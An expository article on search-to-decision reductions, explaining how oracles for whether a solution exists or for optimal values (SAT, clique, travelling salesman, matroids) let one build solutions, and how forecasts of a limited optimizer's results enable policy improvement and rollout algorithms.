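# Search-to-decision reductions and predicting what an optimizer can achieve

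## Three questions about a problem: whether a solution exists, how good the best is, and which it is

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory different problems require. In this field, a search-to-decision reduction is a procedure that builds a solution to a problem from answers to a simpler kind of question, which is whether a solution exists. These reductions matter when someone can predict the result of a search but cannot carry it out. The clearest examples come from route planning and logic, and the most familiar one comes from chess.

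In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in a match (*Chess and Informatics*). An amateur playing Deep Blue that year could not have predicted its next move in most positions, but she could have been nearly certain that she would lose. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on advanced AI, describes this state of mind and names it after the writer Vernor Vinge. The stronger she believes the program is, the less sure she is of its exact moves and the more sure she is that it will win.

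The observer's forecast of the outcome does not come from her forecasts of the moves. To show this, Arbital describes a hypothetical second program, RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities she would assign to Deep Blue's move in that position. At each turn, she has the same beliefs about the next move for both programs, but quite different beliefs about the winner. A surprising move by Deep Blue is bad news for her, because its search has probably found something she missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. She knows, in addition to the probabilities, that Deep Blue selects moves because they lead to wins, and that it does so well.

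*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an everyday example in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. One commenter replied that this is not strange, since anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on. That seems right. The visitor can predict the destination without being able to plan the route because he has evidence about the driver's aim and skill.

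Vinge's Principle, described in the Arbital entry of that name, is the claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could make those moves herself, and would then play at least as well as Deep Blue. A comment under the entry objects that a person could, technically, work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That person could also use those calculations to play chess at Deep Blue's level, just as slowly. The principle therefore holds as a claim about effort, because predicting the moves takes at least as much work as choosing them.

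Does any such argument apply to someone who names only the result? More generally, is forecasting the result of a search easier than producing it? Forecasting is no harder, because anyone who has produced a solution can check how good it is and report that. Whether it is easier is less obvious. If anyone who could forecast how well a search will do could also do as well, then forecasting a result would be as hard as producing it, and a machine that learns to forecast results might need to contain a search of its own, which is a worry in AI alignment.

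Chess is a difficult example to learn from because there is no obvious short proof that White has a win from a given position. Aaronson (2017) points out in *P ?= NP* that such a proof would have to give White's reply to every possible line of play by Black. Complexity theorists have made most progress on problems whose solutions are easy to check.

### Instances, witnesses and NP

An instance is one concrete case of a problem, such as one logical formula or one map of cities. Complexity theorists measure a procedure's running time against n, the written length of the instance. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists usually contrast this with exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that does a billion steps a second would take ten microseconds to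 do n² steps and about 40 trillion years to do 2ⁿ.

Theorists therefore use "polynomial" to mean roughly "feasible". In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson concedes that an algorithm with 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice be much faster than one with n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. He defends the usage by appealing to experience, since the algorithms that people actually find for problems they care about seldom have running times like these.

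A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about instances, and P is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of decision problems whose yes answers have witnesses, which are solutions that prove the answer is yes and can be checked in polynomial time. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is a witness that the puzzle has a solution. Filling in the grid may take an evening, but checking it takes a minute. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial", and every problem in P is also in NP. A no answer need not have a witness, and proving that a puzzle has no solution may require ruling out every possibility.

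An oracle is an imagined subroutine that answers a fixed kind of question in one step, however hard the question is. Oracles make it possible to compare problems whose difficulty is unknown. A problem is NP-hard if an oracle for it would let a computer solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Whether P equals NP is the best-known open question in the field.

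### Four problems, and three questions about one of them

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the question whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Take the formula

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y).

Only setting x to false and y to true satisfies the formula. Each bracket is a clause, and each variable or negated variable in it is a literal. With a fourth clause, (x or not y), no assignment works. 3SAT is the version in which clauses have at most three literals, and it is NP-complete by the Cook–Levin theorem, from the early 1970s.

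Even when no assignment satisfies a whole formula, one may satisfy most of its clauses. In MAX-3SAT the task is to satisfy as many three-literal clauses as possible. Three variables x, y and z can form eight different clauses that mention all three, since each variable may appear with or without a "not". Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the best possible score for the formula containing all eight is 7 out of 8. MAX-3SAT is NP-hard because anyone who knows a formula's best score also knows whether the formula is satisfiable. It is satisfiable exactly when the best score equals the number of clauses.

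In the Clique problem, a clique is a group within a network in which everybody knows everybody else. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem all know one another, and Dora knows only Cem. The largest clique is Ann, Ben and Cem. The decision problem is whether a network contains a clique of at least k members. Here the answer is yes for k = 3 and no for k = 4.

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a map once and returns to the start. Suppose there are four cities, with these distances in kilometres: A–B 20, B–C 30, C–D 25, D–A 35, A–C 40, B–D 45. There are only three different round tours: A–B–C–D–A (110 km), A–B–D–C–A (130 km) and A–C–B–D–A (150 km). Richard Karp proved in 1972 that the decision versions of clique and of the travelling salesman problem are NP-complete.

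The first question is whether there is a tour of at most 120 km, and the answer is yes. The second is how long the shortest tour is, and the answer is 110 km. The third is which tour is the shortest, and the answer is A–B–C–D–A. The first answer is a single bit and the second is the optimal value; only the third gives the salesman a route. The distinction matters little with four cities, because listing the tours answers all three questions at once, but with twenty cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours to list.

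Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, compares these versions for a range of problems and notes that some have no middle question. Plain SAT has a decision version and a search version (produce the assignment) but no score, because one satisfying assignment of a formula is no better than another. MAX-3SAT adds a score, the number of clauses satisfied. The questions also differ in what would prove an answer. A 110 km tour proves that some tour of at most 120 km exists, but proving that 110 km is the minimum also requires showing that no shorter tour exists. Aaronson observes that questions of the form "is the minimum exactly K?" are presumably not in NP.

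### What kind of predictor

A predictor is coarse if it reports only success or failure, or a score, and never the solution or the actions. An amateur who expects to lose to Deep Blue is a coarse predictor, and so is an oracle for the shortest tour length. The two have little else in common, and much confusion about whether "predicting results is easy" comes from treating such cases as alike.

The amateur has only one forecast about one game, while the oracle answers any query, including queries about deliberately altered maps. A search-to-decision reduction needs such an oracle because it works by asking about one altered instance after another. The salesman cannot work out from the number 110 alone which road to take first. Hardness theorems also don't apply to a single forecast, because for any given map there is a trivial program that prints the right number and stops, even if nobody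 knows which number to put in it.

What a predictor reveals about the solution also depends on its precision. Suppose a landslide closes the road between B and C, and the length of the shortest tour rises from 110 km to 130 km. Exact predictions would show the increase, and therefore that every shortest tour used that road. A predictor with errors of up to 10% may report 120 km both times. So a proof that exact values lead to solutions, or that they are hard to compute, does not establish the same for approximate values. That requires separate work, and the answer varies from problem to problem.

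NP-hardness is also a statement about the worst case, so a predictor that is right on 99% of the maps that come up in practice does not contradict it. The failures may be just the hard maps. In an interview in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams says that SAT is "solved all the time in practice", for instance to verify hardware and software designs, although in the worst case nobody knows how to do much better than 2ⁿ steps. But a predictor that is usually right cannot simply replace the oracle in a reduction. If it is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that a hundred answers are all correct is about 37%. The errors may well not be independent, because the altered instances in a reduction can look quite unlike those on which the predictor's accuracy was measured.

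Finally, a forecast may be about a limited optimizer, meaning an actual solver or agent whose result may fall short of the optimum. "Deep Blue will win" is a claim about one program with bounded computing power, and it would remain true even if perfect play would beat Deep Blue every time. A forecaster can run a limited optimizer and read off its score, which isn't possible for the true optimum. If the optimizer runs in polynomial time, so does this forecast, even on problems where the optimal value is NP-hard to compute. Theorems about the hardness of the optimum therefore don't show how hard it is to forecast a particular solver. The question for such a solver is whether forecasting its result can take less work than running it.

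### What the hardness results assume

Reductions don't depend on any unproved assumption. Whether or not P equals NP, one can use a predictor of this kind to build a solution in polynomial time. The further claim that no fast predictor exists does need an unproved assumption. If P = NP, then for all the problems above, forecasting the best result and producing it would both take polynomial time, and the gap between them would be much less interesting.

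Most experts expect that P ≠ NP. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) summarises William Gasarch's polls of researchers, in which the share holding this view rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012. In the 2019 poll, it was 99% among those who had thought hard about the problem. Nobody had published a proof by late November 2026, when Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) reviewed AI-generated results in neighbouring areas. These included two claimed proofs, from OpenAI and Anthropic, that VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of the conjecture for computations with polynomials. Proving VP ≠ VNP would not by itself prove P ≠ NP, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains.

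Even a proof that P = NP might change little in practice, since the algorithm could need n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The theorems describe how running time grows with instance size and do not determine how long any one instance takes. Likewise, the known hardness results for chess concern a generalised game on n × n boards and do not settle how hard the 8 × 8 game is. Deciding which player can force a win in the generalised game is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

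Some hardness results are less secure because they rest on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. A prominent one is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT requires time that grows exponentially with the size of the formula. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the claimed algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of 3SAT formulas exactly, in less than exponential time. OpenAI had checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, but Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* stressed that no independent specialist had yet validated it. A group under Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis, and Williams agreed to examine it. If the refutation holds, it removes the support for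 results that depend on the hypothesis, but not for those that need only P ≠ NP, because the algorithm still takes more than polynomial time.

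## How answers about existence and value build a solution

A SAT oracle reports only whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. Anyone who wants the assignment itself can change the formula a little and query the oracle again. For a formula with variables x₁ to xₙ, the procedure is:

1. Ask whether the formula is satisfiable. If the answer is no, stop.
2. Replace x₁ by "true" throughout and ask whether this restricted formula is satisfiable. If the answer is yes, keep x₁ true. If it is no, replace x₁ by "false" instead.
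3. Do the same for x₂ in the formula that results, then for x₃, and so on up to xₙ.

Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃).

The first answer is yes. Setting x₁ to true satisfies the first clause but reduces the second to "x₃" and the third to "not x₃". These contradict each other, so the second answer is no and x₁ must be false. Setting x₁ to false satisfies the two middle clauses and leaves "x₂" and "not x₂ or x₃". Setting x₂ to true then leaves only "x₃", so the third answer is yes. Setting x₃ to true satisfies it, so the fourth answer is also yes. The four queries have produced the assignment x₁ false, x₂ true, x₃ true.

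The procedure works on every satisfiable formula because no step can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. If the current formula has a satisfying assignment, that assignment makes the next variable either true or false, so when the oracle rules out "true", "false" must work without another query. After n steps, no variables are left and the formula is simply "true" or "false". Since it is still satisfiable, it is "true", and the chosen values satisfy the original formula.

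For a formula with n variables, the search takes n + 1 queries, one for the whole formula and one for each variable. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments, but 301 queries are enough to find one that works, because each "no" eliminates every assignment that begins with the same choices. The only work between queries is substitution, and Hadzilacos puts the total work at no more than a constant multiple of the square of the formula's length. The proof assumes that every answer is correct. After a wrong "yes", the search could continue among assignments that all fail, although checking the final assignment would reveal this.

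### From SAT to every NP-complete problem

SAT is a convenient case because a formula with one variable fixed is still a formula. Other problems, such as 3-colouring, lack this property. The 3-colouring problem is to decide whether a network's points can be coloured with three colours so that neighbours always differ. A network with a few points already coloured is not an instance of that problem, so an oracle for 3-colouring does not directly accept it.

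Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, proves that every NP-complete problem nevertheless has a search-to-decision reduction. The witness, here the colouring, can be written as a string of bits. The question "does this network have a valid colouring that begins with these bits?" is in NP, because the remaining bits are a witness for it. Since 3-colouring is NP-complete, a polynomial-time translation turns any question in NP into a 3-colouring question with the same answer. The reduction therefore translates the question about the first bit into a new network with no colours assigned yet, queries the oracle about that network, fixes the bit, and does the same for each later bit.

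The translation works for every problem in NP, so an oracle for a single NP-complete problem is enough to build tours, cliques and completed Sudoku grids. But the translated instances may look nothing like the ones people care about. In Katz's proof that SAT is NP-complete, the formula describes the run of a checking program, with variables for the contents of every memory cell at every moment. A predictor tested only on ordinary road maps may be useless on such instances.

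Some problems in NP that are probably not NP-complete also have such a reduction. Katz gives the example of graph isomorphism, the question of whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Others, such as factoring, probably have no such reduction. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (Bodirsky and Guzmán-Pro, 2025) shows that some problems in NP are not even equivalent to a problem that splits into instances of itself as SAT does, unless two exponential-time classes are equal.

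### From optimal values to a tour

An oracle for optimal values can serve the same purpose. Suppose the four-city map gains a fifth city, E, which is 30 km from A, 40 km from B, 20 km from C and 20 km from D. The map now has ten roads and twelve round tours. The salesman asks for the length of the shortest tour, and the answer is 125 km. He then picks a road, raises its length to 1,000 km, which is more than all the other roads together, and asks again. If the answer is still 125 km, some shortest tour avoids that road, and he leaves it at 1,000 km. Otherwise, he restores its old length.

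| Query | Road raised to 1,000 km | Shortest tour (km) | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 125 | |
| 2 | A–B | 160 | restores it |
| 3 | A–C | 125 | leaves it at 1,000 |
| 4 | A–D | 125 | leaves it at 1,000 |
| 5 | A–E | 1,090 | restores it |
| 6 | B–C | 140 | restores it |
| 7 | B–D | 125 | leaves it at 1,000 |
| 8 | B–E | 125 | leaves it at 1,000 |
| 9 | C–D | 1,090 | restores it |
| 10 | C–E | 125 | leaves it at 1,000 |
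| 11 | D–E | 1,105 | restores it |

Five roads still have their ordinary length, and they form the tour A–B–C–D–E–A, which is 125 km long.

The roads left at their ordinary length always form exactly one tour. The map has a 125 km tour after every step, because the salesman undoes any change that would leave none. If he restored a road, every 125 km tour used it when he tested it, and lengthening other roads later cannot create one that avoids it. At the end, every road of ordinary length is therefore on every remaining 125 km tour, and such a tour uses no other roads. The University of Toronto course notes *Search and Optimization Problems* (2015) apply the same argument to cliques. An algorithm finds the size of the largest clique, then removes people from the network one at a time, putting a person back only if the size falls without them.

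The salesman needs to leave the roads at 1,000 km because the original map has two shortest tours, A–B–C–D–E–A and A–B–C–E–D–A. If he had tested each road separately on the original map, he would have found only A–B, B–C and D–E indispensable, since the two tours share only those roads. In the actual procedure, the fourth query rules out the second tour by making A–D too long, and he asks the later queries about the changed map.

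With n cities there are n(n − 1)/2 roads, and the procedure takes one more query than the number of roads. For twenty cities that is 191 queries, whereas a full list would contain about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours.

An oracle that answers only yes or no can replace one that reports lengths. No tour on the five-city map is longer than five times the longest road, or 225 km. The salesman asks whether there is a tour of at most 112 km (no), 169 km (yes), 141 km (yes), 127 km (yes), 120 km (no), 124 km (no), 126 km (yes) and 125 km (yes). This binary search halves the range with each question and finds the length of the shortest tour in eight questions. To test each road, he then asks one more question, whether there is still a tour of at most 125 km, so he needs 18 yes-or-no answers instead of 11 numbers.

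Hadzilacos points out that counting upwards from zero could take too many questions. If road lengths have thirty digits, a five-city map takes only about 300 digits to write down, but counting could take 10³⁰ questions, while binary search takes about 100. Counting upwards is fast enough for cliques, because a clique cannot have more members than the network has people.

### How much one answer can tell

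All these procedures use many answers. Could a better one need only a few? Suppose a procedure finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time using only k yes-or-no answers per formula. Then someone without an oracle can run it 2ᵏ times, once for each possible sequence of k answers, stopping any run that exceeds the time limit and checking each result against the formula. One of the sequences contains the correct answers, so if the formula is satisfiable, that run produces a satisfying assignment, and the check identifies it. If no run succeeds, the formula is unsatisfiable.

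Ten answers therefore save at most a factor of 1,024 in time. If k is O(log n), meaning at most c × log₂ n for some constant c, then 2ᵏ is at most nᶜ, and the whole computation takes polynomial time. So if any polynomial-time procedure could solve SAT with O(log n) answers, P would equal NP. Jenner and Torán's survey, *The Complexity of Obtaining Solutions for Problems in NP and NL*, credits the result to Mark Krentel.

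The correct answers also form a witness, since anyone who receives them can rerun the procedure and check the resulting assignment. A search therefore needs at least as many answers as there are bits in the shortest witness. Jenner and Torán note that for all known NP-complete problems, the length of the shortest witness grows at least in proportion to n. Some other problems in NP have shorter witnesses. For example, naming a clique of ten people in a network of 1,000 takes about 100 bits, ten for each person, and about 100 answers would be enough to find it.

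The argument from 2ᵏ runs applies to any hint of k bits, including a forecast, regardless of what the questions are about or who answers them. The size of the largest clique in a network of 1,000 people is a number from 1 to 1,000, or about ten bits. If knowing this number let someone find the clique in polynomial time, she could also do so without it by trying all 1,000 sizes and keeping the largest clique found. Even a perfect forecast of the best score therefore speeds up this search by at most a factor of 1,000. The forecast "Deep Blue will win" is a single bit, so it gives a speedup of at most a factor of two.

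A predictor that accepts restricted instances is far more powerful, even if each of its answers is just as short. The deletion procedure from the Toronto notes finds a largest clique with one query about the full network and 1,000 queries about reduced ones. There are too many possible combinations of answers to try them all, so the argument no longer limits how much the answers can help. Someone with such a predictor can match the best possible optimizer using about a thousand queries and some bookkeeping. They couldn't do this with only a single number from the predictor, unless the problem was already easy.

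However, a number can carry more than ten bits. Suppose the salesman adds 1 metre to the road A–B, 2 metres to A–C, 4 to A–D, 8 to A–E, 16 to B–C, 32 to B–D, 64 to B–E, 128 to C–D, 256 to C–E and 512 to D–E. Any five of these additions come to at most 992 metres, so a tour that was a kilometre shorter than another is still shorter. He asks for the length of the shortest tour on this new map, and the answer is 125.665 km. The only way to write 665 as a sum of different numbers from the list is 512 + 128 + 16 + 8 + 1, so this one query gives him all five roads of the tour: D–E, C–D, B–C, A–E and A–B.

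This is consistent with the counting argument because the extra digits encode the solution. Twenty cities have 190 roads, which would require 190 extra binary digits, so the predictor would have to be accurate to about 57 decimal places. An error of even one metre in 125 km would make the salesman read off the wrong roads. The method also works only if he chooses the map himself.

### Krentel's classification

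In 1988 Krentel compared the difficulty of computing optimal values by counting the yes-or-no questions to an NP oracle that each one requires. Binary search gives an upper bound on this count. The largest clique in a network of n nodes has at most n nodes, so about log₂ n questions determine its size. A logarithmic number of questions also suffices to find the smallest number of colours for a network, or the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. The length of a shortest tour can be exponential in the size of the input, so binary search needs a polynomial number of questions to find it.

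Krentel showed that these problems are complete for their classes, so the optimal value of a suitable instance encodes the answers to as many NP questions as the class allows. To see the main idea of the proof, suppose someone wants the answers to a series of NP questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Let a candidate solution be a list of yeses and noes with a witness for every yes, and let its score be the list read as a binary number, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. No candidate contains a false yes, because a false yes has no witness. If a candidate contains a false no, changing the first false no to yes and answering the later questions correctly gives a higher score. The candidate with the highest score therefore has every answer right.

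Bin packing, the task of fitting objects of various sizes into as few equal bins as possible, needs even fewer questions. A polynomial-time algorithm by Karmarkar and Karp narrows the minimum number of bins to a small range, and a number of questions proportional to log log n is enough to search that range. Jenner and Torán conclude that unless P = NP, the length of the shortest tour is strictly harder to compute than the size of the largest clique, which is strictly harder to compute than the minimum number of bins. They also report that if P ≠ NP and the number of questions is sufficiently below log n, allowing even one fewer would reduce what a polynomial-time procedure can compute.

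Finding an approximate value takes fewer questions than finding the exact one. The size of the largest clique among 1,000 people must fall in one of ten ranges (1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on up to 512–1,000). Four questions are enough to identify the range, which gives the size to within a factor of two. Chang, Gasarch and Lund (2007) proved that finding the size among n people to within a factor k takes about log log_k n questions, and that no oracle of any kind can reduce this by more than a constant number unless P = NP.

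The results above concern best solutions, but a search may not need one. The SAT procedure at the start of this section tries "true" before "false" at every variable, so it finds the satisfying assignment that is largest when written in binary with 1 for true. This can be much harder than finding an arbitrary satisfying assignment. Given any formula F, we can add a new first variable x₀ and form "(not x₀) or F". Setting x₀ to false satisfies this formula. But in its largest satisfying assignment, x₀ is true exactly when F is satisfiable, so anyone who could find that assignment could solve SAT. Jenner and Torán report a theorem by Watanabe and Toda that there is no general way to get the largest assignment from an arbitrary one unless every no answer to an NP question also has a short witness.

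### Asking all the questions at once

If a predictor takes an hour to answer each question, a formula with 300 variables will take twelve and a half days, because each question depends on the earlier answers. With 300 copies of the predictor, it might take an hour if someone can write down all the questions in advance.

That is easy when there is only one solution. For each variable, we can ask whether the formula has a satisfying assignment in which that variable is true, and the answers give the assignment. For the four-clause formula above, they are no, yes and yes. When there are several solutions, the answers can combine values from different ones. The formula (x or y) and (not x or not y) has two satisfying assignments, one with only x true and one with only y true. The answer is yes for both variables, but making both true violates the second clause. The salesman would have the same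 problem if he tested all ten roads separately on a map with two shortest tours.

In 1986 Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani found a way to isolate a single solution without knowing any of the solutions. They flip a coin for each variable to decide whether to pick it, then require that an even number of the picked variables be true. In the two-variable example, the coins are equally likely to pick only x, only y, both or neither. If they pick only x, then x must be false and one solution remains. If they pick only y, the other solution remains. Picking both variables rules out both solutions, and picking neither rules out none. So in this example the condition isolates a solution half the time.

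A formula with more solutions needs more conditions to leave just one. Each condition removes about half of the solutions on average, so a formula with a million solutions needs about twenty. Nobody knows the number of solutions beforehand, so one tries every number of conditions from 0 to n. *On Quasilinear Time Complexity Theory*, by Naik, Regan and Sivakumar, gives the basic lemma that if the formula is satisfiable, then with probability at least 1/4 some number of conditions leaves exactly one solution. The conditions can be written as extra clauses, so a SAT oracle can handle them. For 100 variables, there are 101 numbers of conditions to try and 100 questions for each, and all 10,100 questions can be asked at once. The answers give 101 candidate assignments, which are then checked against the formula. Using ten independent sets of coin flips takes about 101,000 questions and brings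 the chance of failure below 6%, whereas asking in sequence takes 101 questions and never fails.

Asking all the questions at once thus takes about n times as many as asking them in sequence, and this seems unavoidable. In *The Query Complexity of Witness Finding*, Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe (2016) proved that the number needed is proportional to n² when the questions concern only the set of solutions and not the formula's text. They consider a random set of solutions whose size is also random, from a handful to about 2 to the power n/2. A question such as "is there a solution of this kind?" almost always gets a yes if there are many solutions and a no if there are few. The answer is in doubt only within a narrow range of sizes, so it provides about 1/n of a bit on average. Naming a solution takes a number of bits proportional to n, so it takes about n² such answers. Someone who asks in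 sequence can use earlier answers to choose questions whose answers are still in doubt, so n questions are enough.

It is still open whether the coin flips are necessary. Jenner and Torán describe two results about what happens when every computer has access to an additional oracle. With almost any random oracle, a deterministic procedure can find satisfying assignments with all its questions written down in advance, but no such procedure exists with an oracle that Buhrman and Thierauf designed. A proof that would work unchanged with any oracle therefore cannot settle the matter either way.

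The general question goes back to Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985), in *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?* They answered yes for ordinary polynomial-time computation but found the answer less clear for fast parallel computation. To study the parallel case, they used an abstract setting, which *The complexity of parallel search* (1988) develops further. Some sets drawn from a collection of n items are permitted, and so is every subset of a permitted set. For example, the items could be roads on a map, with a set permitted if it contains no closed loop. The oracle reports whether a given set is permitted, and the task is to find a permitted set that cannot be enlarged without breaking the rule. A sequential method takes n questions. It goes through the items one by one and keeps each item that can be added while keeping the set permitted.

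Asking many questions in parallel does not always help much in this setting. Matroids are systems of this kind in which, within any collection of the items, all the permitted sets that cannot be enlarged have the same size. The loop-free sets of roads are one example. *Complexity of Parallel Computation on Matroids* (1985) proved that finding a permitted set that cannot be enlarged takes at least roughly n^(1/3) rounds for n items, even with random choices and an enormous number of questions in each round. It also gave a method that takes about √n rounds. For a million items, these limits are 100 and 1,000 rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The gap between them first narrowed in 2025, when *On the Parallel Complexity of Finding a Matroid Basis* presented a faster algorithm. For road networks, *Optimal Parallel Basis Finding in Graphic and Related Matroids* reduced the number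 of rounds to a constant multiple of the logarithm of the number of roads.

SAT needs only one round because its oracle reports whether any solution meets a list of conditions, while the oracle for permitted sets checks one set at a time. The matroid problem also needs only one round, of n questions, with an oracle for optimal values, which reports the size of the largest permitted subset of any set of items. An algorithm asks at the same time about the first item, the first two, the first three, and so on, and selects each item at which the reported size goes up. For three roads that form a triangle, the sizes are 1, 2 and 2, so the algorithm selects the first two roads, which form a loop-free set of the largest possible size.

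Asking the questions in parallel does not reduce their total length. The SAT procedure writes about n formulas, many of them nearly as long as the original, so its running time grows with the square of the original's length. Naik and colleagues asked whether a reduction could take only quasilinear time, which means n multiplied by some power of log n. They proved that if one could, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows like n^(log n) or a similar expression. At n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

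Their proof refines the argument about trying all possible answers. A procedure that runs in quasilinear time has time to write down only a few questions longer than n/2. Without an oracle, one can try both answers to each of these and settle each shorter question by running the whole procedure on it, where again only a few questions are longer than half of the new length. The lengths halve every time, so after about log₂ n levels only trivial questions remain. The number of short questions hardly matters. So unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, any polynomial-time reduction for SAT must query many formulas more than half as long as the original, however many small ones it also queries. On that assumption, a predictor that is reliable only on small instances is not enough to build a solution to a large one.

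## What forecasts of a limited optimizer's results make possible

An oracle for the shortest tour length gives the result a perfect optimizer would achieve, but real agents fall short of that. A predictor for a real agent gives the result that agent will achieve, including the effects of its mistakes. Someone who can query this predictor about every state she might move to can still do at least as well as the agent.

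Suppose an agent enters a building with two corridors and may open one box. The two boxes in the left corridor hold 3 and 8 coins, and the two in the right corridor hold 6 and 2. The agent goes left and opens the box with 3 coins. If someone had put the agent in the right corridor, it would have opened the box with 6.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value function, v, gives the total reward to expect from each state if all further decisions follow the policy. The agent's values are 3 at the entrance, 3 in the left corridor and 6 in the right one. A visitor who knows the layout and can query these values goes right, where the value is higher. The forecast for an opened box is its contents, so she then opens the box with 6 coins. She gets twice the agent's result without being told what the agent would do.

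She misses the 8 coins because the forecast for the left corridor is for an agent that would open the wrong box there. But her own rule of moving to the state with the highest value is also a policy. In the left corridor it would open the box with 8 coins, so its values are 8 on the left and 6 on the right. Someone with forecasts of her results would go left and collect 8. Repeating this step is called policy iteration, and in a finite problem it eventually reaches the optimum. Each round needs forecasts for a new policy.

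*Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021) states the general result, the policy improvement theorem, as it appears in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. Let q(s, a) be the expected result of taking action a in state s and leaving all later decisions to the agent. If a new policy always picks an action for which q(s, a) is at least v(s), it does at least as well as the agent from every state. To calculate q, the visitor needs the exact value of every state that could come next. She also needs a model of the moves that gives each action's possible next states, their probabilities and the rewards collected on the way.

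To prove this for a task with n decisions, let Wₖ be the expected result when the visitor makes the first k decisions and the agent makes the rest. Then W₀ is the agent's result and Wₙ is the visitor's. Wₖ and Wₖ₊₁ differ only in who makes decision k + 1. If that decision arises in state s, the agent's own action has the value v(s), and the visitor takes the best of all the actions, including that one. If the agent chooses at random, v(s) is an average over its actions, and the best action is at least as good as the average. So Wₖ₊₁ is at least Wₖ for every k, and therefore Wₙ is at least W₀.

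If neither the agent nor the task involves chance, even a yes-or-no prediction of whether the agent will succeed is enough. The visitor moves to any state where the prediction is "yes". Such a state always exists if the agent would succeed from the starting state. The SAT procedure works the same way, except that a "no" from a SAT oracle rules out every solution, while a "no" here means only that this agent would fail.

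### Rollout algorithms

In a combinatorial problem, a state is a partial solution, and an action adds a piece to it. *Rollout Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization* (Bertsekas, Tsitsiklis and Wu, 1997) starts from any quick method that can complete a partial solution. At each step, the rollout algorithm tries every possible next piece, uses the quick method to complete the solution from there, and keeps the piece that led to the best result. The term "rollout" comes from computer backgammon.

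Bertsekas (2010), in *Rollout Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, calls the quick method the base heuristic. One of his examples is the nearest-neighbour rule for the travelling salesman, which always goes to the closest city not yet on the route. The five-city map has these distances in kilometres: A–B 20, A–C 40, A–D 35, A–E 30, B–C 30, B–D 45, B–E 40, C–D 25, C–E 20, D–E 20. Suppose the salesman starts at B and settles ties alphabetically. The rule takes him along B–A–E–C–D–B, which is 140 km long. The rollout algorithm makes these comparisons:

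| Route so far | Next city | Nearest-neighbour completion | Length (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | B–A–E–C–D–B | 140 |
| B | C | B–C–E–D–A–B | 125 |
| B | D | B–D–E–C–A–B | 145 |
| B | E | B–E–C–D–A–B | 140 |
| B–C | A | B–C–A–E–D–B | 165 |
| B–C | D | B–C–D–E–A–B | 125 |
| B–C | E | B–C–E–D–A–B | 125 |
| B–C–E | A | B–C–E–A–D–B | 160 |
| B–C–E | D | B–C–E–D–A–B | 125 |

The algorithm goes to C first. At the next step D and E tie, so it follows the base heuristic's choice, E. It ends with a tour of 125 km, which happens to be the shortest possible. The algorithm uses only the last column to choose, and a coarse predictor would supply only that column. For twenty cities, the algorithm needs 189 completions.

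The tour can't be longer than the nearest-neighbour tour, because the nearest-neighbour rule considers only the current city and the cities still to visit. If the salesman stops at A and restarts the rule there, it continues through E, C and D as before. Bertsekas and his co-authors call a heuristic with this property sequentially consistent. The forecast for the current route then always equals the forecast for one of its extensions, so the best extension's forecast is never worse than the current one. Any greedy rule with a fixed way of settling ties has this property.

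Without it, the guarantee can fail. Suppose a second agent studies the floor plan at the entrance, then goes to the box with 8 coins in the left corridor and opens it. If someone starts it inside a corridor, it has no plan and opens the nearest box. The forecasts are 8 coins from the entrance, 3 from the left corridor and 6 from the right. The visitor therefore goes right and gets 6 coins, fewer than the agent. The forecast of 3 is for an agent that starts in the left corridor without a plan, so it is too low for one that arrives there from the entrance with a plan.

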